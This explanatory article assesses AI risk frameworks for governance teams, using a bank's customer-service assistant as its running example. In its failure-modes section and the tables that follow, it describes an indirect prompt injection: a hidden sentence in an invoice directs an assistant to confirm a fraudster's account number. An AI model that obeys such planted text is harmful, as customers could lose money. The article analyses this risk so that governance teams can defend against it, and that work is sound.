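# AI risk assessment frameworks for governance teams, and whether they reflect how models fail

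## What these frameworks do and how AI models fail

An AI risk assessment framework is a published set of steps, criteria or requirements that organisations use to judge what could go wrong with an AI system and decide what to do about it. The best known are the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a group of standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC, and the EU AI Act. NIST designed its framework as voluntary guidance for organisations of every size and sector, while the EU AI Act is a law that sorts AI systems into risk levels and sets stricter requirements for the higher ones. The main readers of these frameworks are governance teams, the people, usually from risk, legal, compliance and technology, who decide whether and how their organisation may use an AI system.

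A retail bank's customer service department, for example, might want an assistant to answer questions about accounts, cards and fees. A software company supplies the language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The bank adds written instructions, a searchable store of its product terms and access to each customer's recent transactions. The assistant would send customers 200,000 replies a month, and employees would read few of them first. If one reply in a thousand is wrong, the bank would send 200 wrong replies a month, and customers may act on them. The governance team must approve or refuse the assistant, but it did not train the model and cannot inspect the training data. It turns to a framework to help it reach a decision it can defend.

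### Hazard, harm, risk and control

These frameworks take their vocabulary partly from product safety and partly from general risk management, whose definitions differ slightly. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A bank's assistant that can misstate an overdraft fee is a hazard, and the harm occurs when a customer relies on the figure and pays a charge. That loss does not fit easily under health, property or the environment. The definition of harm in the *Risk Lexicon* (2021), from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), would suit the bank better because it also covers economic loss and psychological injury.

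ISO/IEC also breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. As an invented example, if 30,000 of the bank's monthly replies concern fees, one in 500 of those is wrong, and half the customers who receive a wrong reply notice in time, then 60 replies are wrong and 30 customers are exposed to a loss. The split is useful because different people can change each number. The product manager can restrict which questions the assistant answers, the technical staff can lower the error rate, and the screen designer can make a wrong figure easier to spot.

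General risk management defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, calls risk the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. A wrong reply that costs a customer 30 euros and earns the bank 30 euros is harmful in the product safety sense, but under ISO 31000 the customer's loss counts only if it affects one of the bank's objectives, such as treating customers fairly or avoiding fines. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of its AI framework that sets out basic concepts, adapts the ISO wording. It defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, including harm to individuals, communities and society. Two members of one governance team could therefore fill in the same form while considering harm to different parties.

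A control is a measure that maintains or modifies a risk. ISO adds that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The risk that remains once controls are in place is the residual risk. Under ISO/IEC's ranking, designers should first try to remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, since guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For the bank, removing the hazard could mean that the assistant answers fee questions only by displaying the official tariff. A guard would be a filter that blocks any reply containing a figure absent from the tariff. Information would be a line under each reply asking customers to check important details, the cheapest and weakest of these measures.

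### Model and system

To find where a failure starts, the team has to separate the model from the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a present-day model as trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the architecture needed to run them. A system contains one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. A recital of the EU AI Act likewise describes a model as an essential component that needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. These definitions divide the bank's assistant as follows.

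| Part of the assistant | Where it belongs, on the definitions of Sun and colleagues | Who can change it in the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model | The supplier |
| Adapter: extra parameters trained on the bank's own examples | Model | Whoever trains it, bank or supplier |
| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | System | The bank |
| Searchable store of product terms | System | The bank |
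| Temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of words | A setting, outside the model | The bank, if the supplier allows it |
| Filter on replies | System; part of a model in some cases, if it has trained parameters | Bank or supplier |
| The customer's message | Input, outside the model | The customer |

A governance team needs to define the system even more broadly, because the bank is approving a service and its effects on customers. The system includes the model, its instructions, data, tools and users, and the surrounding work process. A failure can start in the model, in the software and data around it, or in the work of the people who use its output. The bank controls the work process and most of the items in the table, but it doesn't control the model's weights, which much of the technical concern is about.

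### The steps of an assessment

Most frameworks set out much the same steps: set the context, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them, treat them and monitor the result. This sequence comes from general standards, chiefly ISO 31000. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and offers it as guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it. A new edition is in preparation, and the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *Risk management*, dates the start of the ballot on a committee draft to January 2026. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, mirrors the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds AI-specific advice where needed, according to the AI Standards Hub's catalogue. NIST arranges similar work under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

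At the bank, setting the context means deciding which customers and questions the assistant will serve, and setting the criteria for an acceptable risk before anyone has a result to defend. The team might decide, for example, to accept no more than 20 wrong statements a month about fees. ISO/IEC also asks the team to include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not plan but that follows from predictable human behaviour. For example, customers will ask the bank's assistant about their taxes, regardless of any instructions on the welcome screen.

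Identification produces a list of what could go wrong. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for its own departments and public bodies, extends the list to risks whose sources the organisation does not control. For the bank, these include everything inside the model it bought. Analysis estimates, in words or numbers, how likely each event is and how serious its consequences would be. It uses one set of criteria so that different assessors interpret the estimates the same way. Evaluation compares the estimate with the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take. The bank can then drop the project, accept the risk, make the event less likely, reduce its consequences, or share the loss with the supplier by contract.

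In treatment, the team turns the choice into named controls, each with an owner and an early-warning indicator. In monitoring, it checks whether the controls work as intended and whether the risks have changed. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* describes the steps as iterative in practice, though guidance often presents them as a sequence. Monitoring results should lead the team back to identification.

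A team can carry out every step correctly and still miss the failure that later occurs, because analysis, evaluation and treatment cover only the risks recorded during identification. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) treat avoiding omissions as the key challenge of identification, and recommend using experienced specialists and checklists. They compiled a long catalogue of risk sources to help, but warn that it is not exhaustive. As ISO/IEC uses the word, "safe" also means protected only from recognised hazards. Whether the bank's team recognises the relevant hazards depends on how well it understands the ways such systems fail.

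### Five ways the assistant could fail

A failure mode is a specific way a model or system goes wrong, with a cause that someone can describe. Five failure modes matter for the bank.

Confabulation is the production of false statements in the same fluent form as true ones. The research literature mostly calls it hallucination. Its cause lies in how developers train models. In the first stage of training, a language model learns which strings of words are likely, and it then produces likely text whether or not the text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this objective leads to errors even if the training data contain none. Their argument compares producing valid statements with the apparently easier task of telling valid statements from false ones, and shows that failure at the easier task sets a floor under the error rate of the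 model's output:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements misclassified when a tester uses the model's probabilities to sort an even mix of valid and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false, and δ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after the first stage of training. For a person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so |V| / |E| is tiny. No pattern lets a model infer a birthday that its training data omit, so classification is little better than chance, err_iiv approaches one half, and the lower bound on err approaches one. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model is expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong at this stage.

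Training data contain many sentences that state a monthly fee, so the model easily learns the form, but the figure for one account at one bank, like one person's birthday, may appear once or never. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid the error. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain when the evidence is thin, and it does reduce the problem. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while an abstention scores zero, so developers who tune for these tests end up with models that answer even when they are unlikely to be right. Although the cause is in the model, the bank can try to reduce the errors by including its current fees in the text the model receives. Kalai and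 colleagues also apply their analysis to models that search for and retrieve documents, however, so errors may remain.

Performance declines on changed data for a different reason. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, while the questions and the correct answers change. Sometimes the inputs change, as when the bank launches a savings product and customers ask about things that were rare when the technical staff tested the assistant. Sometimes the correct answer changes, as when the bank raises a fee and the old figure remains in the model's parameters or in the store of product terms. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant answers 99% of routine questions correctly and 80% of questions about the new product. If the new product accounts for 5% of questions, the bank sends 3,900 wrong replies a month; if its share rises to 30%, the number is 13,400. The model has not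 changed, and no error message appears. The cause lies in the system, whose fixed parts no longer match its changed setting, and the bank is better placed than the supplier to anticipate this. If the team completed its assessment before launch, it will not detect the decline unless someone keeps measuring accuracy.

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text a language model will read. The model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's message and any retrieved documents as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from other content. A fraudster might send a customer an invoice with a hidden sentence directing any AI assistant to confirm a new account number for the payment. When the customer uploads the invoice and asks whether it looks right, the assistant may confirm the fraudster's number. The model is susceptible to the attack, but the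 harm depends on which outside text the system passes to it and what its output can trigger. An assistant that only writes replies can mislead the customer, and if it can also edit a list of payees, the hidden sentence can cause money to be sent to the fraudster. The likelihood of an attack is also harder to estimate than that of an accidental error, because attackers choose their moment and repeat whatever works.

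Specification gaming occurs when a system satisfies the measure its builders chose but not the aim behind it. The bank wants customers' problems solved, but it measures the share of conversations that end without a transfer to an employee. With one version of the assistant's instructions, 70 of every 100 conversations end without a transfer and 65 problems are solved. With another, 80 end without a transfer but only 55 problems are solved, because long, circular replies lead more people to give up. A team that selects by this measure will choose the second version, even if nobody intended the result. The same problem can arise during training, for example when test scores reward an answer over an honest "I don't know". It can also affect the risk assessment itself, since NIST lists oversimplified and gamed measurements among the pitfalls of measuring AI risk. The cause is the choice of objective.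 The fault is in the model if the developer trained it towards the wrong measure, and in the system or the work around it if the bank chose the measure.

Over-reliance is a failure in how people use the model. They stop checking output that is usually right, particularly when it is fluent and checking takes time. NIST cautions that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings and often see them as more objective than humans. At the bank, this affects customers and any employees the team appoints as a safeguard. The assessment form may list "human review" as a control, but reading 200,000 replies at 30 seconds each would take nearly 1,700 hours a month, the full working time of about eleven people. A smaller group would have to sample or skim, and a reviewer who has approved several hundred good replies in a row is poorly prepared to spot a bad one.

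These mechanisms can produce the same symptom. A customer who is told the wrong overdraft fee cannot tell whether the model made it up, took it from an out-of-date tariff store or took it from a planted sentence. A framework that groups harms under broad categories such as "accuracy" or "security" may record all these cases as one entry, but their remedies have little in common. Updating the tariff store does not stop a planted instruction, and a better model does little about a reviewer who has stopped reading its output.

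### Why frameworks leave technical detail to others

Frameworks don't all need to explain prompt injection. NIST wrote its text for any sector and any use, so it cannot cover in detail how one kind of assistant fails. *The Orange Book Management of Risk* deliberately supplies the "what" and the "why" and leaves the "how" to each organisation, because a single procedure would suit few of them. A list of AI failure modes can also become outdated. One written in 2018, the date of the current text of ISO 31000, would now be a poor guide to language models.

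Safety engineering has long divided the work this way. ISO/IEC describes a hierarchy in which basic standards set out general principles, group standards cover families of similar products, and product standards cover one product in detail. A committee drafting a standard must decide whether to assess the known hazards itself or leave that to the manufacturers and suppliers who apply the standard. Some decisions do not belong in a technical document. NIST does not prescribe a level of tolerable risk, because tolerance depends on the use, the law and the organisation. Gipiškis and colleagues consider the acceptability of a risk to be partly a moral question and partly a technical one, and would not leave the moral part to a safety team or its managers alone.

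The division works only if somebody supplies the detail. In mature fields, a product standard can supply it through a requirement that anyone can test, such as ISO/IEC's example of a maximum stopping distance for a machine travelling at 20 kilometres an hour. Gipiškis and colleagues see no equivalent yet for general-purpose AI, and NIST acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. The supplier often does not know how the bank will use the model, and the bank may not learn how the supplier measured risk. A general framework can be reasonable and still leave this gap open, so the fair test is whether it leads a governance team to find the missing information before finishing the paperwork.

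For the bank, that test consists of three questions. Do the texts name the failures that occur, specifically enough that someone without technical training would put them on the list? Do people who apply the texts judge reliably, so that a second team with the same facts would make much the same decision about the assistant? And do the resulting assessments match what happens once the 200,000 replies a month begin, or change it for the better? A framework could pass on one question and fail on another. For example, a text may name prompt injection, but two teams using it may rate that risk at opposite ends of the scale, or agree on a rating that is wrong.

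## How the NIST and ISO frameworks are built

The bank's governance team can reasonably start with the NIST framework, which is free and applies to any kind of AI system. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. The first covers risk and what makes a system trustworthy. The second, the Core, has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. A subcategory is usually one sentence describing a result the organisation should be able to show, such as having determined and documented its risk tolerances.

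### Four functions and seven characteristics

Govern applies to the whole organisation. Its 19 subcategories include an inventory of AI systems, training for staff, executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk, and a contingency plan in case a supplier's high-risk system fails. The other three functions can apply to one system at a time. In Map (18 subcategories), the bank's team would write down what the assistant is for, who will use it, the limits of its knowledge, how employees will oversee it and which parts come from third parties. NIST expects the team to know enough by then to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. In Measure (22), the team would choose metrics, run tests and track risks over time. In Manage (13), it would decide whether to launch the assistant, rank the risks and assign responses to them. It would also need a way to switch the assistant off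 and a plan for monitoring it after launch.

An organisation may select the subcategories of the Core that suit its resources and, once Govern is in place, work through the functions in any order, because NIST does not intend the Core as a checklist. Two banks can therefore both report that they follow the framework even if one has worked through all 72 subcategories and the other only ten. NIST issues no certificate that would distinguish them. However, NIST says that if a system presents an unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage that risk.

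Much of Measure concerns seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST counts validity and reliability as one characteristic and treats it as the base for the other six: safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, including control of harmful bias. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of its intended use, and reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. The characteristics can conflict. If the bank denies the assistant access to customers' transactions, it protects their privacy, but the assistant can no longer explain why a customer paid a particular fee. NIST does not rank the characteristics, but it expects organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and justify the result.

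These describe a system that works, so they give the team little help in finding out why one fails. A made-up overdraft fee and one taken from an out-of-date tariff both count against validity, even though their causes differ. NIST lists adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), poisoned training data and the theft of models or data as common security concerns, but the list doesn't include prompt injection. The text covers changing conditions better. NIST warns on the first page that data can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, in ways that affect how a system works.

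### One line of Measure, applied to the bank

Under the subcategory Measure 2.5, an organisation demonstrates that the system it plans to deploy is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results hold beyond the conditions in which developers built it. NIST's online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for every subcategory. For this one, NIST's *Measure* recommends that teams define the operating conditions, establish several forms of validity, estimate how much results vary, and decide what should happen after an alert.

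The operating conditions are the easiest part to describe. The bank's team might write that the assistant answers retail customers' questions about published fees, in two languages, and passes disputes to an employee.

Construct validity, meaning that a test measures the concept it claims to measure, takes more work because the team has to decide what counts as a wrong reply. Suppose the assistant correctly quotes a monthly account fee of 5 euros but leaves out that customers under 26 don't pay it. A program that compares figures with the tariff would mark the reply as right, even though it would misinform a 22-year-old customer. NIST names the concept, but the bank must write the marking rules. It would be wise to have two people mark the same sample to see whether they agree.

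External validity is the extent to which results carry over to other conditions. Test questions written by employees tend to be more complete and better spelled than those customers ask. The neighbouring subcategory, Measure 2.3, calls for tests in conditions similar to deployment. For the bank, that would mean running real questions from call centre records through the whole system, including the bank's instructions, the tariff store and the filter. A supplier's score for the model alone does not cover most of this.

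The threshold is harder still. Earlier, the team decided to accept at most 20 wrong statements about fees a month. With 30,000 replies about fees, that is one in 1,500. Now suppose it tests 500 replies and finds no errors. If p is the true error rate and n the number of replies tested, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time is roughly:

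p ≈ 3 / n

For 500 replies this gives 0.6%, or 180 wrong replies a month, which is nine times the bank's limit. An assistant that gets one reply in 500 wrong would have an error rate three times the bank's limit and a 37% chance of making no errors in the test. To show that the assistant meets the limit at this level of confidence, the bank would need about 4,500 test replies without an error, or about 7,100 with a single error. Even these numbers assume that the test questions are a random sample of what customers ask and that errors occur independently.

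NIST mentions confidence intervals as a standard approach and recommends that organisations define acceptable limits for performance, but it doesn't specify a confidence level, sample size or error rate. A team without a statistician could file the result from 500 questions under Measure 2.5 and sincerely believe it had demonstrated validity.

Reliability also depends on how a system performs over time. For Measure 2.4, which covers monitoring in production, NIST recommends comparing live results with those from before launch and setting alerts for changes in the inputs or outputs. In the Playbook, NIST leaves the organisation to decide how much drift from the baseline is acceptable. By checking 200 fee replies a week, the bank would quickly notice if accuracy fell to 90%. But if one reply in 500 were wrong, about two in three weekly samples would contain no errors. The bank would have to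 combine samples over several months, or look for errors where it expects them, such as in replies about a newly changed fee.

In the Playbook, NIST describes current AI systems as brittle, with failure modes that are "not well described", and concludes that local evaluation is necessary. To help with that work, its Metrology Center now collects metrics, methods and tools and links them to the seven characteristics, though NIST does not vouch for the suitability of what it lists. In August 2026, NIST was seeking comments on a draft method called TEVV-Athlon, after the abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), by the US standards body ANSI, the draft has four stages in which an organisation builds its own assessment from a set of test events.

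NIST's pilot evaluation, ARIA 0.1, came closer to actual use (NIST, 2025). It combined model tests, red teaming (in which people try to make a system fail) and field testing, and used both expert annotators' judgements and the testers' own perceptions. The bank could copy that design, since customers' reactions to a wrong fee matter as much as the error itself, but it would still have to choose the limit.

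Sector regulators also provide detail. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has issued a framework for its examiners that covers banks' use of AI in customer service and other activities. OCC (2026) has separate parts on testing, performance monitoring and risks from suppliers. An American bank's team would benefit from reading these parts before setting limits under Measure, because the bank's examiners will read them too.

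### The ISO standards and what a certificate attests

NIST's framework is guidance, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains requirements that an outside auditor can check. The requirements concern an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records it uses to direct its work with AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for AI management systems. Its main clauses follow a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting, and share their structure with ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality. A bank certified to either of those standards can therefore add AI to its existing procedures. One annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and another lists AI-specific sources of risk, including model drift and lack of explainability.

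One of the 38 controls covers the same topic as Measure 2.5 and requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system, including the criteria it uses. This is a process requirement, meaning a duty to set up a procedure or keep a record rather than to make the system behave in a certain way. The bank could meet it with a plan to test 4,500 replies and allow at most one error in 1,500. It could also write a plan to test 500 replies and allow one error in 100. A good auditor might challenge the second plan, because the standard expects methods that produce valid results, but the standard sets no error rate that an auditor could use to fail the assistant.

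Certification is voluntary. Dhiman reports that accredited bodies carry out the audits and that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. A certificate means that the management system, within a stated scope, met the standard's requirements at the time of the audit, not that any particular model is accurate or safe. If the bank's supplier shows it a certificate, the team should first read the scope, which might cover one development unit and leave out the product on offer, and then ask what has changed since the last audit.

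The certificate still has some value. It shows the bank that someone outside the supplier has checked for assigned responsibilities, documented tests and a procedure for handling errors, which a buyer usually can't check alone. But a supplier can replace a model several times between annual audits, and attacks can also happen between them. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as support for moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating.

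ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives guidance on AI risk and follows the structure of ISO 31000. Organizations cannot be certified against it. Its annexes list objectives and sources of risk for AI and match risk management activities to the stages of a system's life. At the bank, it would be most useful for identifying risks. A heading on machine learning, for example, would prompt the team to consider the quality of its data. Only people who know the bank could then work out that the tariff store is a copy, that a colleague updates it by hand, and that last year's update was nine days late.

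ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments, which describe in a structured form, usually a questionnaire, whom a system could affect and how. It covers when to do an assessment, who should approve it and what to record, including the system's intended uses, its data, the people affected, likely benefits and harms, and foreseeable failures and misuse. Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 42001 requires such an assessment for systems with a high potential impact on individuals, groups or society.

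This standard addresses a problem with ISO 31000, which counts a customer's loss only if it affects one of the bank's objectives. A team that starts from the bank's accounts may rate a wrong charge of 30 euros as trivial. In an impact assessment, the team would have to consider a customer who needs that 30 euros for the week's food, or one who uses a screen reader and never hears the warning at the bottom of the page. The form also has room for system failures, but the team can enter only those it already knows about.

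### Lists of specific failures

Security specialists and NIST itself have compiled lists that supply more of this knowledge. NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a companion to the framework. A profile adapts the framework to one technology or sector, and this one covers models that produce text, images and other content. It has twelve risk areas:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
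- confabulation
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

Some of these headings describe kinds of content and others describe harms, but a few come close to explaining how failures happen. Under confabulation, NIST explains that generative models make false statements because of how they approximate the statistics of their training data. Kalai and colleagues later formalized that explanation mathematically. The information security heading covers prompt injection, including instructions planted in material that a system retrieves, and the human-AI configuration heading includes over-reliance.

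The Profile also contains more than 200 suggested actions, which NIST assigns to the framework's subcategories. According to the copy on myctrl.tools, the actions for Measure 2.3 include considering a model's benchmark results before fine-tuning it, and checking claims about its capabilities with empirically validated methods. For the bank, these actions go further than the Playbook because they include testing the supplier's claims, but they still set no pass mark.

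NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning covers only deliberate attacks. The 2025 edition separates direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants it in data that the system will read, as in the case of the fraudulent invoice at the bank. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce text. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes mitigations for them. It is open for comment until 18 December.

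A team can consider an attacker's capabilities when it estimates how likely an attack is. A criminal has to get into the supplier's computers to steal a model's weights, but only has to send a customer a file to plant an instruction in an invoice. Both attacks belong under "security", but a team that knows this difference would probably rate the invoice attack as far more likely.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection first. Another entry, excessive agency, covers systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their task needs. At the bank, this would apply to an assistant that can edit a customer's list of payees when its job is to answer questions. Each entry gives examples of attacks or failures and ways to prevent them, so a developer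 can act on it immediately. The list covers confabulation under "misinformation" and treats over-reliance as a related problem. In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list for agents.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a database of attackers' methods. It divides an attack into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the means of achieving them. Case studies show how real attackers or researchers combined them. The bank's technical staff could use ATLAS to trace the invoice attack from start to finish. The fraudster writes the hidden instruction, gets the file to a customer, relies on the assistant to read it, and collects the payment. The bank can place controls at several of these points, for instance by preventing the assistant from confirming account numbers at all.

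The table shows where four of the bank's possible failures would fall.

| Failure at the bank | Generative AI Profile | NIST's adversarial taxonomy | OWASP list for language models, 2025 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a fee | Confabulation | No entry, as there is no attacker | Misinformation | No entry, as there is no attacker |
| An invoice contains a hidden instruction | Information security | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
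| Accuracy falls after a change in fees | No heading of its own | No entry | No entry of its own | No entry |
| The bank rewards conversations that end without a transfer | No heading of its own | No entry | No entry | No entry |

The security lists are the most specific about causes, partly because investigators can reconstruct the steps of an attack. They cover little about failures that don't involve an attacker. ATLAS, for example, includes a technique in which attackers register a software package name that a model keeps inventing, but it has no technique that covers an invented overdraft fee. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, still in preparation, is also limited to security. Its preliminary draft, open for comment until January 2026, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI.

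The general framework does best on the last row of the table. Considering construct validity, under Measure 2.5, would lead the bank to ask whether its favourite statistic measures solved problems, provided the team applies the concept to the bank's own business targets as well as to the model's test scores. None of the lists would prompt that question, so a team that relied only on them would miss this failure. The team could still easily miss the hidden instruction if it relied only on the framework.

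### The case for a general, voluntary process

NIST intends its voluntary, general framework to adapt as the technology develops. According to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page in NIST's online resource centre, more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months. So many contributors were never likely to agree on a common acceptable error rate, and setting one would have made little sense because the harm from an error depends on the use. One wrong answer in 1,500 may be too many when a model answers questions about overdraft fees, but it doesn't matter when a model suggests birthday greetings.

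The better argument for the design is that it lasts. OWASP published its first list for language models in 2023, replaced it with the 2025 edition and then needed another list for agents. NIST has published two editions of its adversarial taxonomy since January 2024 and is working on a third. The sentence in Measure about evaluating security and resilience has stayed the same, and a team can use it for prompt injection in 2026 even though the framework's description of security doesn't mention that attack. A general process also suits small organisations, which can begin with the few subcategories they can manage.

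The argument depends on the team knowing where to look for current detail. The Core does not require anyone to consult OWASP or ATLAS, so a bank that has never heard of them can complete Map without learning that they exist. Letting organisations choose subcategories has a similar drawback, because those without anyone to run the difficult tests are the most likely to leave them out. NIST concedes part of this, writing that the framework alone will not create the accountability, culture and incentives that effective risk management needs, and that in some contexts a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable.

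In the 2023 text, NIST lists benefits that it expects users to gain, such as clearer decisions on whether to deploy a system. It plans to evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future work, which includes finding ways to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy. The original case for the framework therefore rests on consultation and on reasoning about what organisations need, with no measured results from organisations that used it.

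### The revision of the NIST framework

NIST planned from the start to revise the text, with a formal review by 2028 at the latest. The White House brought the revision forward with its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, as NIST notes on its site. The instruction affects Govern most visibly, because one of its six categories covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. These deletions alone would not change what a team has to do to show that an assistant quotes the right fee.

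NIST was still revising its *AI Risk Management Framework* in mid-2026. The framework's page on NIST's main website had a notice in June that version 1.0 "is being revised", and the resource centre had a similar notice in August. NIST was also extending the framework, and in April it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", which will succeed version 1.0, and asked for public comments. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey says in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. Under NIST's numbering rules, a change in the first number marks a major revision, but the announcement's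 picture still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

NIST has released only a draft of version 2.0, though some websites describe it as already published. A bank that begins its assessment now would use the January 2023 text and should record that version in its file. NIST will update the Playbook only after revising the framework, so the suggested actions for Measure 2.5 will probably not change for some time.

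## How frameworks sort AI systems into risk levels

NIST lets each organisation decide how much scrutiny an AI system deserves. Legislators and supervisors usually want more uniform decisions, so they define risk levels and set stricter requirements for the higher ones. The bank's governance team may have to determine the level before it has tested any of the system's replies, and that level affects how much testing and oversight follow. The EU AI Act assigns levels mainly by intended use, while Canada's federal government adds up the answers to a questionnaire. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) tells its examiners to consider the consequences of a failure, how much the system can do on its own, and how closely people oversee it.

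### Intended use in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the intended purpose of a system is the use that its provider specifies, for example in the instructions or the sales material. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank may well be the provider of its assistant, because it combines the supplier's model with its own instructions and tariff store and offers the result as the bank's service. Its team would work through five questions:

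1. Does Article 5 prohibit the practice? The Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, inferring employees' emotions at work.
2. Is the system a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity check? If one of the product laws in Annex I applies, such as those on lifts and toys, Article 6 makes the system high-risk.
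3. Does Annex III list the intended use? It names uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.
4. If so, does Article 6 exempt the system? A listed system can escape the high-risk level if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption.
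5. Does Article 50 apply? It imposes transparency duties on systems that talk to people or generate content, whatever the answers to the other questions.

Customer service is neither a prohibited practice nor an Annex III use, and the assistant has no safety function in a product, so it is not high-risk. The duties in Article 50 still apply, because they cover any product that talks to users, regardless of its risk level (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious, and the system must mark the text it generates in a machine-readable way. The first duty has applied to banks' chatbots since August 2026, although other parts of the law were postponed (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026). Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking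 duty (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

If the bank then let the assistant decide whether a customer qualifies for an overdraft, the assistant would become high-risk, because Annex III covers evaluating a person's creditworthiness. The exemption would be very unlikely to apply, since judging customers by their transactions is profiling. The bank would also have to assess the new version's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Yet the model would be the same, and just as likely to invent figures or follow planted instructions.

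If the bank instead allowed the assistant to edit customers' lists of payees, its level would not change, because Annex III does not list managing payments. A sentence hidden in an invoice could then cause a customer's money to go to a fraudster, and the Act would still require only transparency. The error rate does not affect the level either, so an assistant that gets one fee in ten wrong has the same level as one that gets one in 1,500 wrong.

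When a framework sorts systems by use, a lawyer can do most of the sorting from a product description, before anyone builds the system. A provider also cannot escape the stricter requirements by citing a good test score. Practitioners may still disagree about borderline systems.

One recent addition to Article 5 does depend on behaviour. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act to prohibit systems intended to generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits systems for which such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Someone has to test the system to find out whether an outcome is reproducible, which isn't necessary to establish the provider's intentions. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose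 models, such as the one the bank's supplier sells, depend on the model's capabilities.

### Article 9, the new dates and the missing standards

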